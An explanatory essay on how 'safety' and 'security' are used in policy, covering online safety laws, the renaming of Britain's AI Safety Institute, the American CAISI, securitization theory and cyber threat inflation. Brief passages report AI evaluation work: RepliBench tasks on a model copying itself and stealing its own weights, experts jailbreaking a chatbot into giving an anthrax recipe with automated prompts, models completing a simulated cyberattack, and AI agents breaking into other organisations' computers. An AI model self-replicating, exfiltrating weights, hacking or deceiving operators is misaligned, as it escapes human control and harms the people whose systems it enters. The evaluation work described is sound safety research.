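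The breadth of human security is also its main weakness. In 2001 the political scientist Roland Paris objected that the concept gave officials little help in deciding what to do first, because almost any serious harm could count as a security problem. Putting people first also does not rule out military action. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, defended NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia in the name of human security. In 2012 the UN General Assembly agreed that the concept does not involve the use of force or replace the security of states.

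A human-rights approach to cybersecurity is narrower. Anja Kovacs and Dixie Hawtin argued for one in 2013, and the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC has too. Its advocates don't want officials to treat rights as something to trade for security. They also want to prevent securitization, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures.

In 2015, a working group sponsored by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights on the internet, wrote a definition along these lines. It starts from the familiar confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but adds a purpose, "to enhance the security of persons both online and offline".

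This addition can change what an intelligence agency does when it discovers a flaw in a popular phone. The agency could use the flaw to spy on suspected terrorists, or it could tell the manufacturer. If it thinks only of the state's security, it may prefer to keep the flaw secret. Under the working group's definition, the agency would also have to consider the danger to everyone who owns the phone, including a dissident abroad whose government might find the same flaw. The definition includes no rule for weighing that danger against a possible terrorist attack, so officials and advocates could both accept the definition and still disagree.

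### Objections to the word "safety"

Governments can use "safety" to justify coercion just as they use "security". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, allows states to restrict peaceful assembly when necessary for "national security or public safety". In Texas, the state police are part of the Department of Public Safety. Activists who say "safety" instead of "security" may therefore find that the police use the same word. In an interview about surveillance with the Astraea Foundation, which funds activist groups, a researcher said that abolition requires people to confront their "own sense of safety" and rethink who is responsible for public safety.

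Civil-liberties groups have made similar objections to laws on "online safety". Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act of 2024 created a commission that can order the removal of statements it considers false. Rights organisations warned that the government could use the law to silence critics. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has the more widely accepted aim of protecting children and other users from harm. But it also gives the regulator, Ofcom, the power to make companies use approved technology to look for images of child abuse, even in private messages. Signal said it would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption. The government replied that Ofcom would use the power only where technically feasible, but kept it in the law.

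This dispute involves two groups who both need protection. In 2019 ministers from Britain, the United States and Australia asked Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, unless it could do so with "no reduction to user safety". They were thinking of children whom abusers contact through Facebook's services. Human-rights defenders are also users, and may depend on the same encryption to stay out of prison.

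Supporters of scanning can point out that abusers use encrypted services, and that a law can limit what companies look for. Opponents answer that software that recognises one kind of forbidden picture can be set to recognise another, such as a protest leaflet, if the law changes. The strength of this objection depends on the government and its courts. A company that builds the software for a country with strong courts may later have to refuse requests from countries without them.

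Removing material for safety can also destroy evidence. In 2017 YouTube began using machine-learning software to find extremist videos, and it took down thousands of videos in which Syrians had documented the war. It restored many after complaints. A moderator may have good reason to protect viewers from a film of an air strike, but a lawyer needs the same film to show who dropped the bombs.

Some feminists also object to appeals to safety. People have long told women to stay at home at night for their own safety. Shilpa Phadke, Sameera Khan and Shilpa Ranade studied women's use of public places in Mumbai. In *Why Loiter?* (2011), they argued that women should demand the right to take risks, because offers of protection tend to come with rules about where women may go and how they should behave. Similar advice online would be to post less, use a false name or leave.

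The Safety Reboot partly avoids this. APC says it wants activists to use technology with "pleasure, creativity and curiosity", and the trainer is supposed to ask about their worries before planning the course. A woman who wants to keep writing about sex under her own name can say so, and the trainer can help her prepare for the abuse she may receive.

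## Why governments put "security" in the names of AI bodies

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute because it wanted people to connect the institute with fighting crime and protecting national security. Many activists avoid the word "security" because of similar associations with the police and intelligence agencies. The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June, but didn't replace it with "security".

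### What the British institute was for

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). It opened a week later, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit, and took over the work of a temporary taskforce. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

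The department wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope" and planned tests in four areas. The first was misuse, such as help with cybercrime or weapons. The second was harm to society, including manipulation, threats to privacy and democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination. For the third, the institute would attack models' safeguards to see whether they held. The fourth was abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. The department therefore used "AI safety" almost as broadly as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, though mainly for the most advanced systems.

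The institute was not a regulator and had no power to act on what it found. It would not certify any system as safe, and it was not responsible for decisions about releasing models.

### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The government published his speech as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

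Kyle gave the institute a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Institute staff would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess AI's scientific abilities with civilian and military uses. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised this partnership in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). Kyle also wanted the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

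He then told the conference that the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that his department would deal with bias through its work on checking AI systems and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that supported ways of reducing discrimination. But the government had opened the competition in October 2023, the month Sunak announced the institute, so it did not replace any of the institute's work.

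Ministers gave conflicting accounts of whether the institute's work had changed. In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Yet the government announced in the same press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff "have always focussed on".

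The word "always" doesn't fit the founding paper, in which the department named bias and discrimination among the institute's first priorities. The institute had also invited researchers to apply for grants on these subjects, including the danger that AI would reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Kyle may still have been right about how the staff spent most of their time. He told the broadcaster ITN that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing" (reported by Brooksl). Even if bias was a small part of that work, it was in the institute's remit until ministers removed it.

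### The government's reasons

Kyle wanted the institute to focus on the most serious risks. He told the Munich conference that AI models had reached PhD level on sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and that the institute could get past the safeguards of every model it tested. He also linked security to economic growth, saying businesses would use AI only if they could trust it.

A stronger reason for specialising is that tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have, as the department pointed out in the founding paper. A university researcher can check whether a model rejects job applicants with foreign names, but would find it much harder to judge whether the model's advice on making a nerve agent would work. A government with a limited number of experts has good reason to give them the tests that nobody else can do.

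Kyle's other argument was that the staff were scientists and shouldn't make political decisions. This is a good reason not to let them rule on which opinions a chatbot may express, but a weaker reason to stop them from studying bias, because they can measure bias without deciding what the law should do about it. For example, they could report how often a face recognition system misidentifies people with dark skin and let Parliament decide how to respond. When they study weapons, they already report what a model can do and leave others to decide whether to release it.

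Kyle also claimed that the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute, but gave no evidence of what they expected. At least one journalist understood the new name more narrowly than Kyle intended. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reported "a definite shift towards cybersecurity", although ministers had given equal prominence to biological weapons, fraud and child abuse.

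### What critics expected to lose

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the remit. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet companies.

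The Dutch scandal supports Birtwistle's objection only in part. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Families fell into debt, and some lost custody of their children. No hacker or criminal was involved, so an institute that looked only for people misusing AI would have had no reason to investigate. But the software was far simpler than the advanced models the British institute tests, so the institute would probably not have examined a system like it even under its 2023 remit.

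Other critics worried about accidents. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, noted that the government's examples all had "a clear perpetrator". It compared focusing on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aircraft while ignoring whether the aircraft is safe. An AI system that ran part of an electricity grid could fail disastrously even if nobody misused it. Meyer reported that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok".

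Ministers had encouraged this reading by leaving loss of control out of their press release. But Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He repeated in his letter to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves". The critics' fear of a narrower remit was therefore justified for bias but not for loss of control.

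### What the institute did under its new name

In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself without permission. The tasks included getting money, renting computers and stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The researchers concluded that the models of the time couldn't spread by themselves but could do many of the steps. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. It awarded its first grants, to 60 research teams, in February 2026.

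In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's directors warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Although they led a "security" institute, they evidently still found "safety" the natural word for this work.

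They also continued to work on misuse. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused until the experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, then produced a recipe. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack. The test had taken five months to build, and one of the models solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

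The AI Security Institute also kept some of its work on harm to society. Its website features a study of political persuasion that it published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The 2023 plan had put persuasion in the same category as bias and discrimination. Perhaps the institute kept studying it after the change of name because a foreign government could use a persuasive chatbot to interfere in an election.

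None of this makes up for the loss of work on bias. After becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham dissolved the department that Kyle had said would handle it. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the business department took over AI regulation, while the culture department kept online safety and misinformation. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work. Birtwistle said in 2025 that it was unclear whether anyone outside the institute had a plan for harms like bias, and breaking up the department has made that less clear.

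The new name didn't bring new legal powers either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judges the institute highly effective but points out that it still can't compel companies to share their models. In September 2026 the institute said that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the purpose was "to help keep people safe" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

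### Vance and the politics of "safety"

Three days before Kyle's speech, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and insisted that American AI must stay "free from ideological bias" and not become a tool for censorship. The Spectator introduced its transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, with his remark that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

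Vance said he wanted the internet to be "a safe place", but he contrasted two things that governments do in the name of safety: stopping a predator from preying on a child, and stopping an adult from reading an opinion that officials consider misinformation. His complaint about censorship was aimed at something like the "trust and safety" work of online platforms, and his complaint about regulation was aimed at people who wanted to slow AI down. A chemist who tests whether a model could help make a nerve agent might have no part in either, but would still have "safety" in their job title.

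The word "bias" had also taken on two meanings. Birtwistle was worried about systems that discriminate against groups of people, whereas Vance was worried about models with political opinions built into them. Kyle's statement that his scientists weren't deciding what counted as bias could therefore reassure Vance's supporters and alarm Birtwistle.

Meyer thought Britain was renaming its institute as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Donald Trump. The timing fits, since Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week. Kyle's promise to stay out of freedom of speech also addressed one of Vance's main complaints. But Britain gave its own reasons for not signing, including a lack of "practical clarity" about global governance. Kyle told ITN that his decision came from six or seven months of seeing the institute's work,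 and his warning about losing control of AI had little in common with Vance's speech. Washington's approval may have been a welcome result of the new name, but none of the official documents shows that it was the reason for the change.

### The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States had opened its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* confirms the change.

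In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but also that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick may have meant to remove rules on model output but keep weapons-related tests. But he described both as matters of national security, which shows that people can attack "security" as a pretext for censorship just as they attack "safety".

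In its announcement, the department used "safety" only in the institute's old name. It told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. CAISI would also defend American companies against foreign regulation that the department considered unnecessary. Kyle had kept loss of control in the British remit, but the department didn't list it among CAISI's tasks.

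Some of the American body's work continued after its name changed. While it was still called a safety institute, it had set up a taskforce on AI and national security with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. NIST reports that the taskforce kept growing under CAISI. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

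In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that tested for a kind of bias as well as for hacking and jailbreaks. It found that the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models used for comparison. This test fitted CAISI's instructions to look for "malign foreign influence". An institute can therefore judge the political slant of a model's answers without calling the subject either bias or safety.

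### Institutes that kept the old word

Few other countries followed Britain or the United States in renaming their AI bodies. The table compares the names in use at the end of 2024, shortly before Britain made its change, with those in use in 2026.

| Country or group | End of 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
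| Canada | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Australia | No institute yet | AI Safety Institute |
| France | No institute yet | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

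Australia chose "safety" for its institute's name after Britain had dropped the word. Despite the different names, the two governments agreed in May 2026 that their institutes would share research and could exchange staff. They also planned to study cyberattacks and develop common testing methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes the subject as "AI security and safety".

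France announced its institute in January 2025, two weeks before Kyle's speech, so it can't have copied the British name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) translates *sécurité* in the French name as "Security", but "Safety" would also be a reasonable translation.

The international network's present name contains neither word. When its ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described them as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". The network adopted its present name in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new emphasis on the science of measurement and does not mention American objections to "safety". A neutral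 name was also convenient because some members had dropped "safety" from their names, some had kept it and others had never used it.

Even in Britain, people still commonly use the old word, "safety". When the government announced more money for the AI Security Institute in October 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* called it funding for "artificial intelligence safety".

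### The words of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, nineteen months after Vance's speech, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement about the most advanced AI models. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The title contains neither "safety" nor "security", but a cybersecurity magazine added "safety" in its headline, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

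The signatories used "safety" in the text too. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes long passages in which they promise to develop the technology "safely", improve "the safety of their systems" and ensure "a safe future for everyone". In these passages, "security" appears only in the words "cybersecurity" and "biosecurity".

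Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board would receive the reports. The companies also promised to ensure that their models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

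Trump's officials could accept "safety" in this accord because it covers hacking, weapons and models that misbehave, but not opinions or misinformation. Vance had also complained about regulation, and the accord imposes none. Circumstances had changed too, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and gives officials 60 days to propose a new one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but until the legal definition changes, American officials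 could correctly use "super intelligence" for ordinary AI, such as the software that sorts an agency's email.

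## Does the word "security" win money and attention?

Governments spend far more on security than on AI safety, so people who want public money for work on AI have a reason to call it security. It is harder to tell whether the word itself helps. A government that gives a renamed institute more money may be reacting to a hacking scandal rather than to the new name, and a minister who warns of a grave threat may get no attention.

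### How politicians turn an issue into an emergency

The best-known account of what politicians achieve by calling something a security issue comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known in international relations as the Copenhagen School. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) calls this process securitization. A speaker, usually somebody with authority, claims that a threat to the survival of something, the "referent object", demands urgent action. If an audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures that the audience would otherwise have rejected.

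Suppose a minister tells parliament that foreign hackers are about to poison the country's water, and asks for the power to read private messages without a warrant. The minister is the speaker, the population is the referent object and parliament is the audience. If the members accept the claim and suspend the usual protections, the minister has securitized the issue. If they ask for evidence and vote the proposal down, the attempt has failed.

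Appeals to security don't always win support. In October 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and urged the Senate to pass a cybersecurity bill. The next month 51 senators voted to move the bill forward, nine fewer than it needed. Opponents objected to the burden on businesses, as they might have done with any other bill.

Buzan and colleagues place public issues on a scale. At one end, the state ignores the issue. In the middle, politicians debate it, make decisions about it and fund it. At the far end, where the issue is securitized, they treat it as an emergency and may break their own rules. A bigger budget therefore doesn't show that anyone has securitized an issue, since governments also fund ordinary issues such as schools and roads. If the word "security" brought an AI institute more money but no exceptional powers, the word would have worked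 as ordinary political persuasion.

Using the word "security" is neither necessary nor sufficient to securitize an issue, which a speaker can do by talking about survival and urgency. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that Buzan and colleagues accept a "metaphorical security reference" as enough, but exclude "social security" because it concerns individuals and is largely economic.

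Buzan and colleagues thought desecuritization was usually better in the long run, because people can question a government's claims more easily in ordinary debate than in an emergency.

### Three ways of making a cyberattack seem urgent

In 1998 Buzan and colleagues mentioned hacking only as an issue that the Pentagon had tried to securitize, with no wider effect on other security issues. By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this was out of date. They argue that a computer network seldom gets much political attention on its own, so speakers link it to something larger. A failed server at a bank is a nuisance to customers, but it becomes a political emergency if people believe it could bring down the banks, then the economy, then the state.

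Hansen and Nissenbaum found three ways of talking that were especially common in cybersecurity. They call the first "hypersecuritization", describing a chain of disasters that follow one another almost instantly. For a 1996 exercise, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, imagined Russians looting Western banks by computer, viruses causing plane and train crashes, power cuts at airbases and manipulation of the stock market. Nothing on this scale had happened, so people who warned of cyberwar had to borrow comparisons such as Pearl Harbor, whereas those who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima. Critics could accuse the people warning of cyberwar of exaggerating, but couldn't prove that the disaster would never come.

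Speakers can also appeal to everyday experience. Someone whose credit card number has been stolen may find it easier to believe that hackers could loot a bank. Accidents can have the same effect. In June 2007 a server at the Danish Medicines Agency broke down without being attacked, leaving 20,000 Danes without their medicine. These appeals also make ordinary people responsible for the threat. The US government's 2003 cybersecurity strategy told each American to secure their own part of the network, and FBI officials suggested licences for computer owners, like driving licences.

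The third way, "technification", is to present an issue as one that only technical experts can settle. Few voters or politicians can check what a computer scientist tells them about an attack, and much of the evidence is secret. Experts can therefore make a warning more credible while seeming politically neutral. Hansen and Nissenbaum caution that handing an issue to technicians is different from returning it to public debate. For example, whether a government should monitor its country's internet traffic is a political question, even though an engineer can explain how to do it.

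The three work well together, and people who talk about AI can use them too. A campaigner might describe an AI system shutting down the power grid, remind listeners of fraudsters who clone a relative's voice, and then quote a famous computer scientist.

### American institutions, 1996 to 2003

Some of the alarm began among computer scientists. *Computers at Risk*, the 1991 report with "safe computing" in its subtitle, warned that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Hansen and Nissenbaum treat this passage as an early attempt at securitization. The choice between "safe" and "secure" did not make the warning any more dramatic.

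They cite the institutions that followed as proof that the attempt succeeded. In 1996 President Bill Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure, such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security gave cybersecurity a prominent place, and President George W. Bush issued the *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*.

Cybersecurity had gained attention and staff, but warnings about computers weren't the only cause. Clinton created his commission and Congress created the department after physical attacks, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001 respectively. The commission reported in 1997 that it had found no sign of an imminent cyberattack that could cripple the country, though it warned against complacency.

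The measures were also less exceptional than the language. Bush's strategy said that private companies were generally best equipped to respond, and that the federal government should not intrude into homes and small businesses to secure their networks. Congress gave the government wide new powers of surveillance in the same period, but mainly to catch terrorists. Hansen and Nissenbaum are right that officials had securitized cybersecurity by 2003 if that only requires new institutions, but there is much weaker evidence that the public let the government break its usual rules to protect computers.

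### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of the capital, Tallinn, to a military cemetery. Many of the country's ethnic Russians protested, and police arrested 1,300 people. One person died. Attackers then disabled the websites of the president, the parliament, several newspapers and the two largest banks, among others, by flooding them with requests. They also posted a false apology in the prime minister's name.

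Estonia's defence minister called the attacks "a national security situation". The speaker of parliament compared them to a nuclear explosion, according to Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011). *The New York Times* called them "the first real war in cyberspace".

Estonia's most important audience was NATO, whose members promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO sent experts but did not treat the incident as a military attack. Hansen and Nissenbaum give two reasons. First, Estonian officials claimed to have traced some of the attacks to the Russian government, but Russia denied it. The hackers had used hijacked computers in about 50 countries. Second, the attackers left the power supply and other vital services alone. Lawson quotes a researcher from the NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Tallinn who later described the immediate effects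 as "minimal" or "nonexistent".

Hansen and Nissenbaum call Estonia's attempt partially successful. It got worldwide attention, and over the next year NATO adopted a cyber defence policy and backed the centre in Tallinn. But Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004, three years before the attacks. The alarm may have helped Estonia get it approved and funded.

Officials don't always get even the public's attention. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of millions of its employees. The American Conservative quotes a remark that the breach was widely described as the "cyber Pearl Harbor", yet "most Americans didn't notice".

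### The charge of threat inflation

Political scientists call it threat inflation when powerful people create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) accused American politicians, officials and defence contractors of inflating the threat of cyberattacks. Brito and Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets, and they wanted to prevent unnecessary spending and regulation of the internet.

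Brito and Watkins describe how a claim can gain authority without gaining evidence. In April 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese and Russian spies had penetrated the American electricity grid. Its only sources were unnamed intelligence officials. Three months later the head of a congressional subcommittee on cybersecurity quoted the article at a hearing. Brito and Watkins compare this to the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Vice President Dick Cheney cited a *New York Times* report on Iraq's nuclear program that was based on information from his own administration.

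They also object that people who warn of cyberwar lump together very different events. In 2008 an influential commission reported that the Defense Department's computers were probed "hundreds of thousands of times each day". A probe checks whether a computer has an opening, and most probes lead to nothing. Television journalists, also relying on unnamed sources, wrongly blamed hackers for a blackout in Brazil.

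Some of the people who gave the warnings stood to gain. Mike McConnell, who had run the National Security Agency, told newspaper readers in 2010 that the country was losing a cyberwar. By then he was a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cybersecurity services to the government. Brito and Watkins fear a "cyber-industrial complex" and point to the B-70 bomber program of the late 1950s. Seventy of the 96 senators had a major part of that program in their states. Congress demanded more money to close a supposed gap with the Soviet Union, although the head of the air force had testified that the United States was well ahead.

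The computer scientist Jeremy Epstein replied in Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*. He reluctantly agreed that contractors were chasing the money, but said researchers had described the problem long before the contractors arrived. He conceded that thousands of probes a day do little damage, but compared them to constant rattling of a doorknob, which suggests that the house is in a bad neighbourhood. He thought it unreasonable to demand figures before acting, because nobody insists on an accurate count of foreign spies before paying for the CIA. He also argued that an attacker might be able to deliberately cause a power failure like the accidental one across the northeastern United States in 2003.

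Epstein's argument shows that a threat can be real even if some people profit from it, but not how large the threat is. Brito and Watkins had already accepted that the threat was "real and pressing". The two sides disagree mainly about how much evidence the public should see before the government spends money or makes rules. Epstein would rely on experts, but the public can't easily tell an expert's honest judgement from a sales pitch when the evidence is secret, and he himself complained that governments classify too much of it.

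Later events supported parts of both arguments. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, which showed that attacks on power grids were possible, but engineers restored the supply within hours. The quick recovery is close to what Lawson expected. In a shorter paper, also called *Beyond Cyber Doom* (2011), he used research on disasters to argue that societies rarely collapse in a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation they largely organised themselves.

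Lawson also wrote that frightening stories "seem to have paid off". He pointed to a White House cybersecurity coordinator, the military's Cyber Command and several bills in Congress. But in 2008 malicious software had spread from a flash drive into the US military's classified networks, and defence officials later called this a turning point, so they might have created Cyber Command even without stories about the collapse of civilisation.

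### Cybersecurity budgets and AI safety budgets

In raw figures, the US and Britain give far more money to cybersecurity than to AI safety. In 2024 the US Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) nearly $3 billion and set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, so CISA received almost 300 times as much. Britain's 2022 cyber strategy came with £2.6 billion over three years for cybersecurity and replacing old computer systems, or about £870 million a year. The AI Security Institute received £66 million in 2025–26, about a thirteenth of that.

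However, these bodies do different work. CISA helps protect federal networks every day, and much of the British money paid for equipment, while the AI institutes mainly test products and do research. Comparing research programmes is fairer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has typically spent around $70 million a year on its cybersecurity programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, and planned about $10 million a year for its AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. On this comparison, the ratio of security to safety spending is about 7, rather than nearly 300.

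The remaining gap could have causes other than the word. Cybersecurity is decades older, and its losses are easier to count. In 2024, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI accidents, and a finance ministry may reasonably pay more to prevent damage it can measure.

Transport presents the same puzzle. The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, has a budget of more than $10 billion a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gets a small fraction of that, although about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. Securitization theorists often use comparisons like this to argue that security threats get more than their share. But government budgets leave out much of what a society spends on safety. The security agency employs tens of thousands of screeners, while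 the highway agency mostly writes rules for carmakers, who pass the cost of airbags and better brakes on to drivers.

The word "security" doesn't protect an agency from cuts, either. In 2025 President Donald Trump proposed cutting the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by $491 million, about a sixth, and complained about its work on misinformation.

### The British institute before and after its new name

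Britain's institute is the closest thing to a test, because it has had "safety" and "security" in its name at different times. The table lists the main decisions about its funding.

| Date | Name at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI taskforce, then AI Safety Institute | An initial £100 million for the taskforce, then a promise of steady annual funding for the rest of the decade |
| April 2025 | AI Security Institute | £66 million for 2025–26 |
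| October 2025 | AI Security Institute | Plans for £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| October 2026 | AI Security Institute | An additional £120 million |

"Safety" had attracted plenty of money. In late 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a UK Parliament committee that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety". Her department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley Park summit alone, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. Early in 2025, before the institute was renamed, a Treasury minister wrote in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance* that the government was committed to "supporting and growing" it.

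The institute's funding didn't rise immediately after the name change. Seven weeks later, DSIT (2025) described the £66 million as "continued investment". In October, DSIT (2025) planned to cut the budget by about 9% the following year and then hold it flat, to "maintain current operations". Inflation would further reduce the budget's value. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the plan, only the institute and Britain's contribution to European research would receive less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26.

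Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million for those four years was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers published that plan, which was mainly about economic growth, a month before they renamed the institute.

The terms of its research grants also stayed much the same. Under its old name, the institute offered up to £200,000 for each project on "systemic safety", the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). After the name change, it offered the same maximum from a £5 million Challenge Fund, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

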